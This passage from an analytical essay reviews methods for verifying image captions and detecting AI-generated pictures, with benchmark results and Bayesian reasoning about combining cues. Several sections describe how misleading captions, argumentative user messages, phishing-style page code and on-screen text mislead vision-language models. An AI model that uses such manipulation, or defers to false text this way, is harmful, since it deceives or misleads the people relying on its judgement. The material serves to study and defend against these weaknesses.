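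A context recovered while checking one caption can also help people check later ones. Six students judged new captions for 30 pictures whose earlier caption the system had correctly called false. Three of them then saw COVE's context, and the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 34.4% to 85.6%. The other three saw SNIFFER's explanations, and theirs rose from 38.9% to 60.0%. SNIFFER's explanations usually covered only what was wrong with the old caption. Knowing that the Mabi picture wasn't taken in City A, for example, wouldn't help much with a new post that placed it in City B in 2024. The study was small and used only cases that the systems had got right, so it shows the value of a correct context but doesn't measure how often COVE provides one.

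### When the answer is already on the web

*Fact-Checking at Scale* (Phan, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores on COSMOS, which has 1,000 test images. When asked directly whether each picture and caption were out of context, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 86.2% of the time. The paper's two search-based methods, SearchOOC and HierOOC, scored 96.0% and 95.3%. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 93.0%.

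SearchOOC follows a fixed sequence:

1. It searches Google with the picture and caption.
2. If any page it finds explicitly describes the pair as out of context, it gives that answer.
3. If the results include a well-known site that restricts access, such as the New York Times, or a page that contains the picture and caption, it answers that the pair is not out of context.
4. If neither rule applies, it asks o4-mini.

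The second step leaks the answer when it finds an existing fact-check of the picture. Fact-checks are very good evidence for someone checking a post, but they usually appear after the false claim has spread, so a test on old claims doesn't show how well the method would work on the day a claim appears. SearchOOC made 40 errors per 1,000 pairs, compared with 138 for o4-mini alone. Phan and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of that reduction came from existing fact-checks.

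The third step has its own problems. *COSMOS* acknowledges the New York Times for help in collecting its data, so a rule that trusts any pair found there may suit this dataset unusually well. On other sites, a false caption can appear on the same page as the picture just because someone posted them together. SearchOOC compares pictures using a fingerprint that still matches after resizing, and compares captions by their wording. As Phan and colleagues describe it, passing either comparison seems to be enough. If so, SearchOOC could find the Mabi picture on Wikimedia Commons and accept the caption about City A, even though that page shows the caption is false.

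HierOOC filters its evidence more carefully. It collects web pages, along with names from the picture and caption, then filters the results by site, language, repetition and similarity. A language model removes material that doesn't fit the case, and a final stage reasons about what is left. Filtering out repetition removes some copied reports, but a filter for inconsistent evidence could also discard the one page that contradicts a false caption. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't isolate the benefit of searching, because HierOOC uses a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. HierOOC's score also differs from SearchOOC's by only 7 pairs in 1,000, which is too little to say which method is better.

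Both methods were part of an entry to a 2025 competition on verifying media. Phan and colleagues' table shows their full system in second place in the main task, with 644.65 points to the winner's 844.22, although they write that it had a clear lead.

### When there is no earlier copy

Reverse image search found no web pages for 172 (28%) of the 624 real cases in 5Pils-OOC. Fact-checkers had investigated these pictures, so an empty result doesn't show that a picture is new. If new pictures never had earlier copies, an empty result would multiply the odds that a picture was reused by about 0.28. The evidence is weaker still if some of the pages found for the other 452 cases appeared only after the false claim.

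Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026), in *NewsRECON*, look for articles about the event instead of copies of the picture. They collected 415,193 articles from the New York Times and the Guardian, from 2010 to 2023, and kept the 88,859 that seemed to describe events people could photograph. A language model wrote up to five captions for each article, describing pictures that might plausibly go with it. To date and place a new picture, NewsRECON takes these steps:

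1. A version of CLIP trained for the task finds the articles whose invented captions best match the picture.
2. A second network reorders them by how well each article's location fits the picture, and the top article gives the place.
3. The system groups articles that share a location and have similar publication dates.
4. A third network ranks the groups by how well their place and period fit, and the top article gives the date.

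For the Mabi picture, this might find reports on the 2018 floods even if nobody had put that exact picture online. Those reports would be a lead rather than proof, because they wouldn't contain the picture, and it might show a similar town flooded in another year.

The researchers tested NewsRECON on news photographs from the TARA dataset, after removing from the archive any article that contained a test photograph. They also gave NewsRECON's top three articles to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5VL-7B.

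| Method | Date correct | Place correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRECON | 3.2% | 30.0% | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 3.2% | 32.5% | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B with NewsRECON's articles | 4.8% | 35.5% | 59.4 |

The combined score is more generous than the other columns because it gives credit for near misses. If d is the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true places, the location part is:

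location score = max(0, 1 − d / 1000)

A location guess that is 250 km off scores 0.75. The date score also gives some credit for the right century, decade or year. Because of this partial credit, a score of 59.4 doesn't mean the system is right 59% of the time. Even the best combination found the correct date for only about one picture in 20.

On the 172 real cases with no search results, the combination scored more than 8 points higher than COVE. COVE did better on the full set, where it could usually use reverse image search. It would make sense to search for copies of the image first and use the archive only if that fails.

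Extra articles can also introduce errors. In a sample of 50 TARA pictures, they led Qwen2.5VL-7B to correct a wrong location in five cases and to change a right one in six. Overall, though, accuracy on location rose by 3 points. The model clearly doesn't always disregard irrelevant articles, and false ones might also mislead it.

An archive can't help with an event that nobody has reported yet. This one also ends in 2023 and comes from one American and one British newspaper, so it probably misses many local events elsewhere.

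### Asking whether the evidence is enough

A system that must always answer "true" or "false" will guess when it has found nothing useful. Ni's system, SAFE-MR, separately estimates whether the caption is false and whether it has found enough evidence to decide. In the Mabi example, the caption is false regardless of what the search finds, but the evidence is sufficient only if the search finds the Wikimedia page.

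SAFE-MR first divides the post into small claims, such as "this is a flood", "it happened in City A" and "it happened in 2025". It then links each claim to the evidence and estimates whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. It treats nearly identical reports as one source, so ten copies of a post count no more than the original.

The network then gives a probability p that the caption is false and a probability s that the evidence is sufficient. It measures its uncertainty about the caption as:

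u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value of u is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. SAFE-MR answers only if s is at least 0.52 and u is at most 0.38. The limit on u means that p must be at least about 93% or at most about 7%. If p is 97% but s is only 0.3, SAFE-MR abstains. A system that used only p would confidently call the caption false, perhaps because captions about floods were often false in its training data.

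To teach the network what counts as sufficient, Ni changed the evidence during training. Adding an irrelevant page should leave both estimates the same. Removing the decisive page should lower s, and the training penalty for failing to do so is:

penalty = max(0, 0.2 − s(before) + s(after))

If s falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. If it falls to 0.6 or lower, there is no penalty. The correct label for the caption never changes, because losing a document doesn't make a false caption true.

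Ni compared SAFE-MR with a simpler network that had the same evidence and image features. When both had to answer every time, SAFE-MR was 91.5% accurate on NewsCLIPpings and the simpler network was 89.4% accurate. On VERITE, which contains 1,000 real examples, the figures were 77.4% and 72.0%. On XFacta, a set of recent real examples that also includes manipulated images, they were 86.4% and 81.0%.

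He also took 600 posts from the three datasets and damaged their evidence in eight ways. SAFE-MR's accuracy was 84.6% with clean evidence, 78.2% when the sources included misleading material, 76.4% when they conflicted and 64.3% with no outside evidence. Removing the features that describe a source's reliability and independence lowered its F1 score on this test from 78.5% to 74.2%, so attention to copied and doubtful sources seems to help.

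The most relevant test is how often a system is wrong when it can choose which cases to answer:

| How the system chooses | Errors when it answers 80% of cases | Errors when it answers 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for its answer | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| A separately trained selector | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| SAFE-MR | 8.5% | 5.5% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Averaged over the clean and damaged evidence, SAFE-MR was right 78.1% of the time, so it made about 1,180 errors in 5,400 cases. If it was wrong on 8.5% of the 4,320 cases it would answer first, it made about 370 errors there. That leaves about 810 errors in the remaining 1,080 cases, an error rate of 75%. Such a high rate is surprising, though misleading evidence could make a network do worse than a coin flip. Somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

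Sufficiency is also partly a matter of judgement. GPT-5.6-Sol suggested the training labels, and people reviewed them. When a second person checked 600 of the labels, the two reviewers agreed on 82%. Ni gives no margins of error. Ni also acknowledges that the underlying models may have seen some of the claims or their fact-checks in training, a leak that blocking websites during a search can't fix.

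### Letting the model choose its searches

COVE and SearchOOC carry out the same searches whatever they find. A human fact-checker would adapt, for instance by reading a sign in the picture, searching for the name on it, and then looking at the picture again. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a vision-language model work this way. At each turn, the model can inspect part of the picture, search for pages or images, read a page, or compare the picture with another one. The model can take up to 24 actions before it must give a verdict and cite its evidence.

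EviScene assesses whether the situation in a picture is factual, but it receives no caption, so its task is slightly different. Given the Mabi picture alone, it should correctly identify the flood as real, but that wouldn't expose a false caption in the accompanying post. It could detect the false date only if the date were printed on the picture.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,527 pictures, of which 377 showed factual situations and 1,150 did not. Most of the pictures were AI-generated, including many of the factual ones, so recognising a generated image wasn't enough to tell whether the situation it showed was factual. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) and the share of all cases in which the verdict was correct and the explanation contained sufficient evidence.

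| Model | Balanced accuracy: picture only | With searches | Correct with sufficient evidence: picture only | With searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.87% | 78.13% | 3.67% | 50.49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.64% | 81.57% | 9.10% | 42.89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.58% | 62.42% | 5.57% | 32.68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.70% | 72.34% | 1.70% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | – | 79.05% | – | 52.26% |

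Searching improved the evidence much more than the verdicts, partly because a model that can't search has little to cite. But the trained model still lacked sufficient evidence for about a third of its correct verdicts, so a correct verdict doesn't mean that the model found out what happened. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded every answer, including its own, and helped to train the small Qwen model, so the grading might have favoured either model.

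Each kind of search contributed. Without web search, the trained model's balanced accuracy fell to 74.37% and its share of correct, well-supported answers fell to 35.89%. Without image search, they fell to 74.52% and 40.01%. Removing the model's ability to read pages and compare pictures had a smaller effect, with scores of 76.55% and 46.04%.

Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites, which reduced the leak that affects SearchOOC. The block was particularly necessary because some of their false pictures came from those sites. But it doesn't remove newspaper articles or posts that repeat a fact-checker's conclusion. A stricter test would exclude every page published after the picture began to circulate, although page dates are often missing or wrong.

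Their results will also be difficult to reproduce exactly. EviScene depends on commercial services for web search, reverse image search, page reading and text recognition, any of which could later return different results. Wang and colleagues plan to release their data, code, models and training investigations, which would let others examine the training evidence but not rerun the same live searches. For COVE, Tonglet and colleagues gave every system the same stored web evidence, so differences between the systems didn't come from changes in Google's results. NewsRECON avoids live search altogether. Its code and list of article addresses are public, so other researchers can rebuild its archive as long as the newspapers keep those articles available.

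Cost can also limit a search. Phan and colleagues used a service that allowed 100 free searches a month, so their system stops looking for a picture's date at the first confident result. For the Mabi picture, that result might be a post with the 2025 caption, and the system would not reach the 2018 record.

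## Combining cues when some of them may be false

Someone who checks a picture usually has several weak cues instead of one strong one. Suppose a photograph comes with a claimed date and place, but the sun is too high for them, the weather record shows rain although the streets are dry, and one object doesn't suit the scene. Each mismatch could have an innocent explanation. Together, the mismatches are less suspicious if one such explanation could account for several of them.

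### Multiplying likelihood ratios

If the cues are independent, Bayes' rule applies to them one after another and their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × LR(sun) × LR(weather) × LR(scene)

Suppose the odds of deception are 1 to 1,000 before the checks, and the likelihood ratios are 20 for the sun, 15 for the weather and 10 for the scene. Their product is 3,000, so the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% probability of deception. The sun check alone would raise the probability to only about 2%.

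The formula requires checks to be independent only within each group of pictures. Among honest pictures, failing one check must not make a picture more likely to fail another, and the same must be true among deceptive ones. Results will still be correlated across all pictures because deceptive pictures fail more checks than honest ones, but this doesn't make the formula wrong.

Checks that find nothing wrong belong in the product too, because listing only the mismatches overstates the case. With the ratio of about 0.28 from COVE's real cases, an empty reverse image search would reduce the odds in this example from 3 to 0.84, and the probability to 46%.

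### Two mismatches with one cause

Suppose the photographer never set the date on the camera. A wrong date implies the wrong sun position and the wrong day's weather, so one honest mistake explains both mismatches. The formula must then use the weather's ratio among pictures that have already failed the sun check.

Suppose the weather check flags 45% of pictures with a wrong date and 3% of pictures with the right one, which gives the ratio of 15. If every honest picture that fails the sun check has a wrong date, the weather check flags 45% of those too, the same share as among deceptive pictures. The ratio is then 1, so the weather check adds no evidence of deception. The odds of deception are 20 × 10 to 1,000, or 1 to 5, which makes the probability about 17% instead of 75%.

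Partial dependence distorts the result nearly as much. If wrong dates cause only half of the sun mismatches among honest pictures, the weather check will flag 24% of the honest pictures that fail the sun check. Its likelihood ratio is then about 1.9, and the probability of deception is about 27%.

Image detectors' errors overlap in practice too. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested ten visual detectors, six VLMs specialised in forensics and eight general-purpose VLMs. If the general-purpose models' errors were independent, their individual miss rates imply that all eight would have missed the same image only once or twice in 600. In fact, all eight missed the same 89 images. All ten visual detectors missed the same 94, compared with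 about 23 expected if their errors were independent. Agreement among several similar models that a picture is real is therefore much weaker evidence than the product of their separate likelihood ratios would suggest.

Detectors of different kinds are less likely to miss the same images. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 images that every visual detector had missed, or 48%, not far below its overall recall of 60%. But combining detectors carelessly can make a flag weaker evidence that an image is fake. Gemini alone had a false positive rate of 1.57%, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 38. B-Free, a visual detector, caught 79 of the images that Gemini missed. If a system flagged every image that either of them flagged, recall would rise to 73%, but the false positive rate would rise to between 3.1% and 4.7%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap, and the likelihood ratio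 would fall to between 16 and 23. Across all pairs of a visual detector and a general-purpose model, Yu and colleagues found that this rule typically added about as many percentage points to the false positive rate as to recall, which means more extra false alarms than extra correct flags when few images are fake.

### Text that overrides the picture

Multiplying ratios also assumes each cue is what it seems to be. A false caption can affect what a VLM reports about the picture itself, removing the disagreement that should have exposed the caption.

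In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten VLMs questions that could be answered from a picture. They added a short text that was correct, false or irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the correct and false texts, and the prompt warned the VLMs that the text might contain errors. One test used everyday photographs. Another gave the VLMs a screenshot of a web page and page code that named the wrong brand, as a phishing site's code might, and asked which brand the page belonged to.

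| Model | Photographs: no added text | Photographs: false text | Web pages: no added text | Web pages: false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 90.20% | 90.24% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 88.68% | 89.76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 88.84% | 84.80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 89.68% | 86.48% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33% | 49.29% | 87.44% | 41.44% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 78.60% | 55.32% |

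The effect isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet was unaffected on both tests. A model's accuracy without the text also doesn't predict how well it resists the text. Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate of these models on the plain photographs but lost 35 percentage points with the text added.

Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy with false text by only 4 points. Further training on 1,000 examples raised that accuracy to 82.72%, but lowered the model's accuracy with correct text from 92.76% to 87.01%.

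In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 920 questions that all 11 of their VLMs had answered correctly. They then sent each model one message arguing for a plausible wrong answer. For example, if the highest bird in a picture was flying, they might argue that the lack of motion blur showed it was sitting. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers, while GPT-4o mini kept only 16.3%. False arguments about visual details reduced average accuracy the most, to 43.5%.

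These results probably reflect deference to the user as well as trust in text, because the false claim came from the person asking the question. GPT-4o, for instance, was right only 26.4% of the time when the user simply insisted on the wrong answer, but about 80% or more when the user gave reasons or claimed expertise. The tests also used models that are now old, with extended reasoning switched off, so the average is a poor estimate for current systems.

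False text can also appear in the image itself. For *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,057 video samples in which on-screen text contradicted the scene, agreed with it or was absent. They report that current video models tend to repeat the text when it contradicts the scene. In one example, a person is securing wooden beams, the text mentions cutting metal, and the model's output describes metal cutting.

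This problem predates today's VLMs. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A word written in an image is strong evidence, for a model trained on captions, of what the caption will mention. The newer results show that models that can describe the whole scene can make a similar mistake.

### Why the text wins

A model may follow the text without trusting text more than images. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested this with 2,765 questions for which a picture and a passage supported different answers. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, then measured how the preferences of four open VLMs changed.

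Taking logarithms turns a product of likelihood ratios into a sum. Let e_T be the logarithm of the ratio that the text alone provides in favour of its answer, e_V the same for the image (negative if the image favours the other answer), and π₀ the model's preference with neither. The formula for the model's preference s is:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

A model that combined independent evidence correctly would have β_T and β_V both equal to 1. Barua and colleagues fitted these weights using cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences when both were degraded. With the fitted weights, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, compared with 48% to 72% when both weights were fixed at 1. A rule that followed the more confident source also did worse than the fitted formula.

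When inputs were clean, the text's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's, because a passage can state an answer outright while a model has to interpret a picture. On one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds as much weight as images, but the text's evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so text still contributed nearly twice as much (2.88 × 0.675 ≈ 1.94).

The formula has no separate term for the writer's honesty. Scrambling the words weakens the text as evidence, but false text can carry as much weight as true text if it is fluent. This is a reasonable explanation for the earlier results, although the four main models are small and the researchers measured preferences between two given answers instead of free descriptions.

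A system can ask the VLM about the picture before showing it the caption, record the answer, and compare the answer with the caption in a separate step. This keeps the caption from influencing the first estimate. Words inside the picture can still influence it unless the system crops or covers them.

### When surrounding text helps

Removing text can also remove useful evidence. For 126 of their AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the whole post or screenshot and a crop of the picture. They asked the models whether each version was real or AI-made. The table shows how many percentage points recall changed after cropping, grouped by what the crop removed.

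| Removed by cropping | Images | General-purpose VLMs | Forensic VLMs | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI watermark or disclosure | 25 | −23.0 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Text about the claim | 44 | −10.8 | +12.1 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | −6.9 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| All | 126 | −12.8 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol depended most on the surroundings, and its recall fell from 61.90% to 34.13% without them. It rejected one picture of a train because of a watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. When a caption placed two cricketers at the 2026 final, it questioned whether they had appeared together there, but it accepted the same pictures without the caption.

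The cricket caption helped because the model treated it as a claim to test. Deng and colleagues had instead asked what a picture showed and offered the text as information, which may be why their models were more likely to accept it. Surrounding material sometimes hurt detection here too. Cropping it out lost 178 correct detections across the eight general-purpose models and gained 49, though some of the gains may have come from showing the picture at a larger size.

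Watermarks probably help less in ordinary use. Visible watermarks and disclosures could help qualify an image for the benchmark, so such images may be over-represented. More importantly, none of the 638 genuine photographs has a separate version with surrounding text, so the comparison can't show how often text makes a model reject a real picture. Someone could also add a generator's logo to a genuine photograph to discredit it, and a model that relied on logos would wrongly reject the photograph.

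A cautious system could run the model on both the full post and the crop, then report any difference. If the model flags the post but not the crop, a reviewer knows to examine the logo or caption. Counting the two answers as independent votes would be a mistake, because the same model produced both from the same picture.

### Two tools that combine checks

The Verification Assistant, which Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, is part of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users. A user submits a web address or a media file. The tool extracts the text, images and links and automatically:

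- searches databases of earlier fact checks for similar text and images;
- looks up whether a website or account appears on lists of unreliable sources;
- rates the text for signs such as persuasion techniques, subjectivity and machine generation.

For an extracted image, the tool recommends further checks, including metadata, forensic analysis, location and signed C2PA records. The user chooses which to run and interprets the results. The tool gives no overall score, so a good average can't hide a bad cue, but the user has to notice which cues are related. Persuasion and subjectivity scores come from the same sentences, so two high scores may be little more evidence than one. They are also weak evidence about the image, since people write emotionally about real events too.

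Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who gave the tool 3.56 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. They also watched journalists and researchers use it, and used the feedback to improve its explanations. According to service logs for 2025, the tool failed to extract content for 30.82% of requests, partly because some addresses were wrong or inaccessible. None of this measures whether the tool helps people reach more accurate conclusions.

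Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification*, automated more of the work. Their system tests the claimed place, date and event of news images and videos:

1. It takes keywords from the title and description and collects about ten Google results.
2. It selects representative video frames and transcribes any speech.
3. GPT-4o summarises what the web sources say about the place, date and event. It reports agreement if their dates span less than a month, partial agreement for one to three months, and otherwise calls the date unverifiable.
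4. GPT-4o compares the frames with that summary and looks for signs of editing or AI generation.

A person validates the final report and handles violent material that GPT-4o refuses to process. The researchers demonstrated the system on one of the 50 cases in a competition and did not report its accuracy.

That case shows how easily a pipeline can count a claim as evidence for itself. The description gave the videos' location as the Ukrainian town of Lyman, so the search returned articles about Lyman. GPT-4o's answer then cited Ukrainian colours, Cyrillic documents and the general surroundings as support for the location, with the caveat that no sign named the town. Those details would fit many towns in eastern Ukraine, so they barely help distinguish Lyman from its neighbours. The articles confirm that fighting took place there, but not that the videos show it. Searching from the video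 frames would be a more independent test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, including unreliable coordinates from GPT-4o's memory and the lack of a dedicated detector for AI images.

### Acting on a disagreement

A system can reject a suspicious image, decline to judge it, gather another view or ask a person. The best choice depends on the consequences of each option as well as the probability p that the image is deceptive. Suppose that accepting a deceptive image has a loss of 10, rejecting a genuine one has a loss of 50, and asking a reviewer, who for simplicity is always right, has a loss of 1. Accepting the image then has an expected loss of 10p, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 50(1 − p).

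| Probability of deception | Let it pass | Reject it | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 47.5 | 1 |
| 17% | 1.7 | 41.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

With these invented penalties, sending a picture for review has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of deception is between 10% and 98%. If no reviewer is available, a picture that is 75% likely to be deceptive should still pass, because the penalty for a false accusation is so high. A bank checking a photograph before a large transfer might instead penalize a missed deception more heavily, since an honest customer can usually send another photograph.

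Declining to judge is useful when the evidence can't settle the matter, which Ni's sufficiency estimate is meant to detect. But it leaves the decision to someone else, and it can be the wrong default for a machine that must act. It is also hard to evaluate with most benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, for example, told the general-purpose models to choose "real" or "fake" even when the evidence was inconclusive.

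Another cue helps most when the remaining explanations predict different results. For the photograph with the possible clock error, asking for other pictures from the same camera would help more than checking another weather source. Suppose 90% of photographers whose camera had the wrong date can supply pictures with the same error, but only 10% of deceivers can. If the pictures arrive, the probability of deception falls from 17% to about 2%. If they don't, it rises to 64%. The same principle applies to edited images. Most of the tested systems accepted both the edited image and its original on 17 of 20 pairs in WildAIGC-Bench, but a person who has both can compare them directly.

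A reviewer who reads the caption and the model's verdict first may look for details that fit them, and so may not be an independent check. Reviewers also need time and tools. In tests by Luo and colleagues, people without a search engine missed most false captions. A moving car can't wait for a reviewer, so its software has to gather more frames or sensor readings while slowing the car if that is safe.

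### Unusual scenes that are real

Rare events are a particular problem because news photographs often show them. A boat in a street suggests manipulation on an ordinary day but not during a flood. Suppose the scene check flags half of deceptive pictures and 5% of ordinary honest ones, which gives the ratio of 10 in the first example. If it flags 20% of honest news photographs, the ratio for news is only 2.5. With independent sun and weather cues, the probability of deception falls from 75% to 43%.

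A system that only queues pictures for review can reasonably flag the boat. One that removes posts automatically needs a stricter threshold, even though it will miss more fakes, because a false alarm could suppress evidence of a disaster while people need it. A self-driving car shouldn't ignore a horse-drawn wagon just because the wagon was flagged, since even a mislabelled object may be solid.
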